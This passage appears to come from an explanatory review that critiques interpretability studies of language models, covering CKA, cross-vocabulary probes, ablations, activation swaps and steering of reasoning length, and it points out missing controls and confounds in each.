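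The second measurement does involve rules. The team wrote sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA, using two vocabularies with no words in common. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" therefore share a rule and nothing else. For each vocabulary, they made a table of similarities between the hidden states of all its sequences:

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

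where $\sigma^2$ is the median squared distance. They then compared the tables with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which works much like a correlation and is 1 when the tables match perfectly. Alignment was highest in the interior of the network.

Sequence length can explain this result, although shared words can't. Three of the six rules (ABA, ABB and AAB) give three-word sequences, and the other three (ABAB, ABBA and ABBB) give four-word sequences. If a layer represented only sequence length, both vocabularies would produce the same table, and CKA would be 1.

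CKA can also be high when there is no shared structure. If all the hidden states are equally far apart, every sequence in both tables has a similarity of 1 with itself and $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$ with every other sequence, so the tables match perfectly. Layers whose hidden states are closer to equidistant will therefore tend to score higher, whatever those states represent.

Using only the four-word rules would remove the difference in length, and shuffling the sequences of one vocabulary would show how much alignment remains when the rules no longer correspond. The team's description of the CKA method includes neither control, so the alignment is weak evidence of grouping by rule.

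### Probes on what each layer adds

The probes are much better designed. Zhang and colleagues used six rules, each four words long, with 20 sequences per rule in each vocabulary. Each sequence contains two complete examples of the rule and the first three words of a third. They trained a linear probe to identify the rule in one vocabulary and tested it in the other, then swapped the vocabularies. A classifier based on word counts would fail this test because it would not have seen any of the test words in training.

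With six rules, guessing gives an accuracy of 17%, but a probe can do much better without using the examples at all. The three words of the unfinished example already narrow the choice to two rules:

| Unfinished example | Possible rules |
|---|---|
| AAB | AABA, AABB |
| ABA | ABAA, ABAB |
| ABB | ABBA, ABBB |

A probe that distinguishes only these three beginnings and then guesses gets 50%, so accuracy must exceed 50% to show that a layer has combined the unfinished example with the complete ones. An untrained copy of the network would be another useful baseline, because identical words start with nearly identical vectors, and even random attention could pick up some of the repetition.

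In the paper's results, rule accuracy rises in the middle layers, while accuracy at identifying the last visible word does not follow the same pattern. The team interprets this as a shift from words to rules. But the probes were applied to each layer's update, $\Delta = h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}}$, not to the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state encodes a word as $(5, 0)$ and the next layer adds $(0, 1)$ for the rule. A probe on the update can detect only the rule, but the new hidden state, $(5, 1)$, still contains the word. A t-SNE map of such states would probably cluster by word.

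The probes therefore show what the middle layers add, but not that these layers replace information about words. The two accuracies are also hard to compare. Each vocabulary has 120 sequences, which gives 20 examples per rule but only about four per word if the vocabulary contains 30 words, so the changes from layer to layer are more meaningful than the gap between the curves.

### Removing layers and heads

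For the fourth claim, Zhang and colleagues skipped a layer and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. If a later layer normally adds a vector of length 10, and skipping the earlier layer shifts that vector by 4, the disturbance is 0.4. In other experiments, they skipped the layer only while the model read the prompt, or subtracted its contribution from the input of one later layer. Removing middle layers generally caused larger disturbances than removing the outermost ones.

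This measure counts every change equally, whether or not it concerns a rule or alters the answer. The team also removed attention heads one after another, starting with the most "abstract", and tracked the accuracy of answers on GSM8K. Accuracy fell faster than when they started with the "memory" heads, and typically faster than when they removed random heads. The paper also mentions a performance crash of "up to 400 percent". That can't be a fall in accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, so it must refer to another measure, such as an increase in loss.

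The random heads came from all layers except the first and last, whereas the "abstract" heads are concentrated in the middle. The difference in results could mean that middle-layer heads matter more, so random heads from the same layers would be a fairer control. GSM8K also requires a model to read English, do arithmetic and write a coherent answer, so a model could fail for many reasons unrelated to abstract rules.

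Above all, the probes detect ABBA and ABBB in word patterns, but the interventions remove heads and measure performance on maths problems. No experiment changes the representation of ABBA to that of ABBB and checks whether the model completes the pattern differently.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, ran an experiment of this kind on transformers they trained from scratch. The model sees a complete example of ABA or ABB and two words of a second example, and has to supply the third. Given "cat dog dog, sun pen", the answer is "pen". The difference between the two rules lies in the example's third word, so the team changed the hidden state there, at every layer:

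$$h' = h - \hat{e}_{\text{ABB}} + \hat{e}_{\text{ABA}},$$

where each $\hat{e}$ is the average hidden state at that position for one rule. If the model uses this representation, its answer should become "sun". The share of answers that change in this way is the flip rate.

With ordinary training data, the flip rate was 98%. The team then restricted the training data so that each word appeared only as A or only as B, so a model could succeed by remembering each word's role. The flip rate fell to nearly zero, although accuracy on test sequences of the same kind stayed near the maximum. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the model trained on the restricted data also failed when the words switched roles. A low flip rate doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule, but here the swap revealed a difference between the models that ordinary accuracy did not.

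On PCA maps, the hidden states at the last position clustered by word in early layers. By the final layer, they separated by the correct output word, not by its role as A or B. As in the cellular-automaton maps, the groups near the output reflect the prediction. Li and Webb established the role of the abstract representation with the swap.

If the probes clearly beat 50%, Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that middle layers add information about word patterns in a form that carries over to new vocabularies. They also show that components in those layers matter for solving maths problems. They do not establish that the second result depends on the first, or that abstract reasoning takes place mainly in the middle layers.

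### Quick-thinking and deep-thinking prompts

In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) made layer-wise t-SNE plots of two R1-style models, which are language models trained, like DeepSeek-R1, to write out long reasoning before they answer, often with interruptions such as "Wait" or "Hmm". The team took 200 GSM8K problems and added an instruction to each, asking for either "detailed" or "concise" reasoning. The two kinds of prompt separated at around layer 8 in the 28-layer model and layer 11 in the 36-layer model, and mostly stayed apart up to the last layer.

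The pairing is useful because both groups contain the same problems, but the prompts differ in a word that the model has just read. In the early layers, the differences between problems probably dominate, so each prompt's nearest neighbour is the same problem with the other instruction, and the colours mix. Once the instruction has a larger effect than the problem, two clusters form. The maps alone therefore show the depth at which the instruction starts to dominate the hidden states. Asking for an answer in "French" or "German" might well produce similar maps, and would be a useful control.

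Du and colleagues take the separation as a hint that the thinking instruction lies along a nearly straight direction. A t-SNE map can't show that, but the team then tested the idea properly. They averaged the difference between the paired hidden states and used the model's output layer to translate it into words, a technique called the logit lens. In the middle layers, this gave words such as "detailed" and "extensive" in one direction and "concise" and "shorter" in the other. This result is less surprising than it may seem, because the prompts contain the words "detailed" and "concise".

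The steering experiments are more persuasive. The team added different amounts of the direction to the hidden states in layers 8 to 15 of the shallower model and layers 11 to 22 of the deeper one. Pushing towards "detailed" made words such as "but" and "however" more likely relative to "so" and "therefore" in later layers, and made "Wait" more likely at the output. Pushing the other way had the opposite effect, and stronger pushes had larger effects. Steering these layers also controlled answer length more reliably than steering other groups of layers.

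In the 28-layer model, the pattern held for 371 occurrences of "Hmm" and for 731 occurrences of "Wait" in answers to medical questions. This is good evidence that the direction affects how long the models reason and how often they write words that signal a second thought. It doesn't show that the reasoning becomes more abstract or more accurate, since a model can write "Wait" and then repeat the same mistake.

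The table sets out how far each paper gets with the four claims:

| Claim | Kazemian and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Points group on the map | Yes, by pattern and then by next value | Main argument doesn't use a map | Yes, by instruction |
| 2. Hidden states group in the original space | Probes read both properties from the full vectors | Weak support, because length could explain the alignment | No direct measure of grouping |
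| 3. The grouping carries over | Yes, to unseen rules | Yes, to a new vocabulary, if probes clearly beat 50% | Steering has similar effects on medical questions |
| 4. The model uses it | Masking shows where information comes from, but no swap tests the clusters | Removals show that middle layers matter, not that the rule representation does | Steering changes wording and length as predicted |
| Conclusion earned | A general look-up procedure that works for new rules | Middle layers add information about word patterns | A direction that controls the length and style of reasoning |
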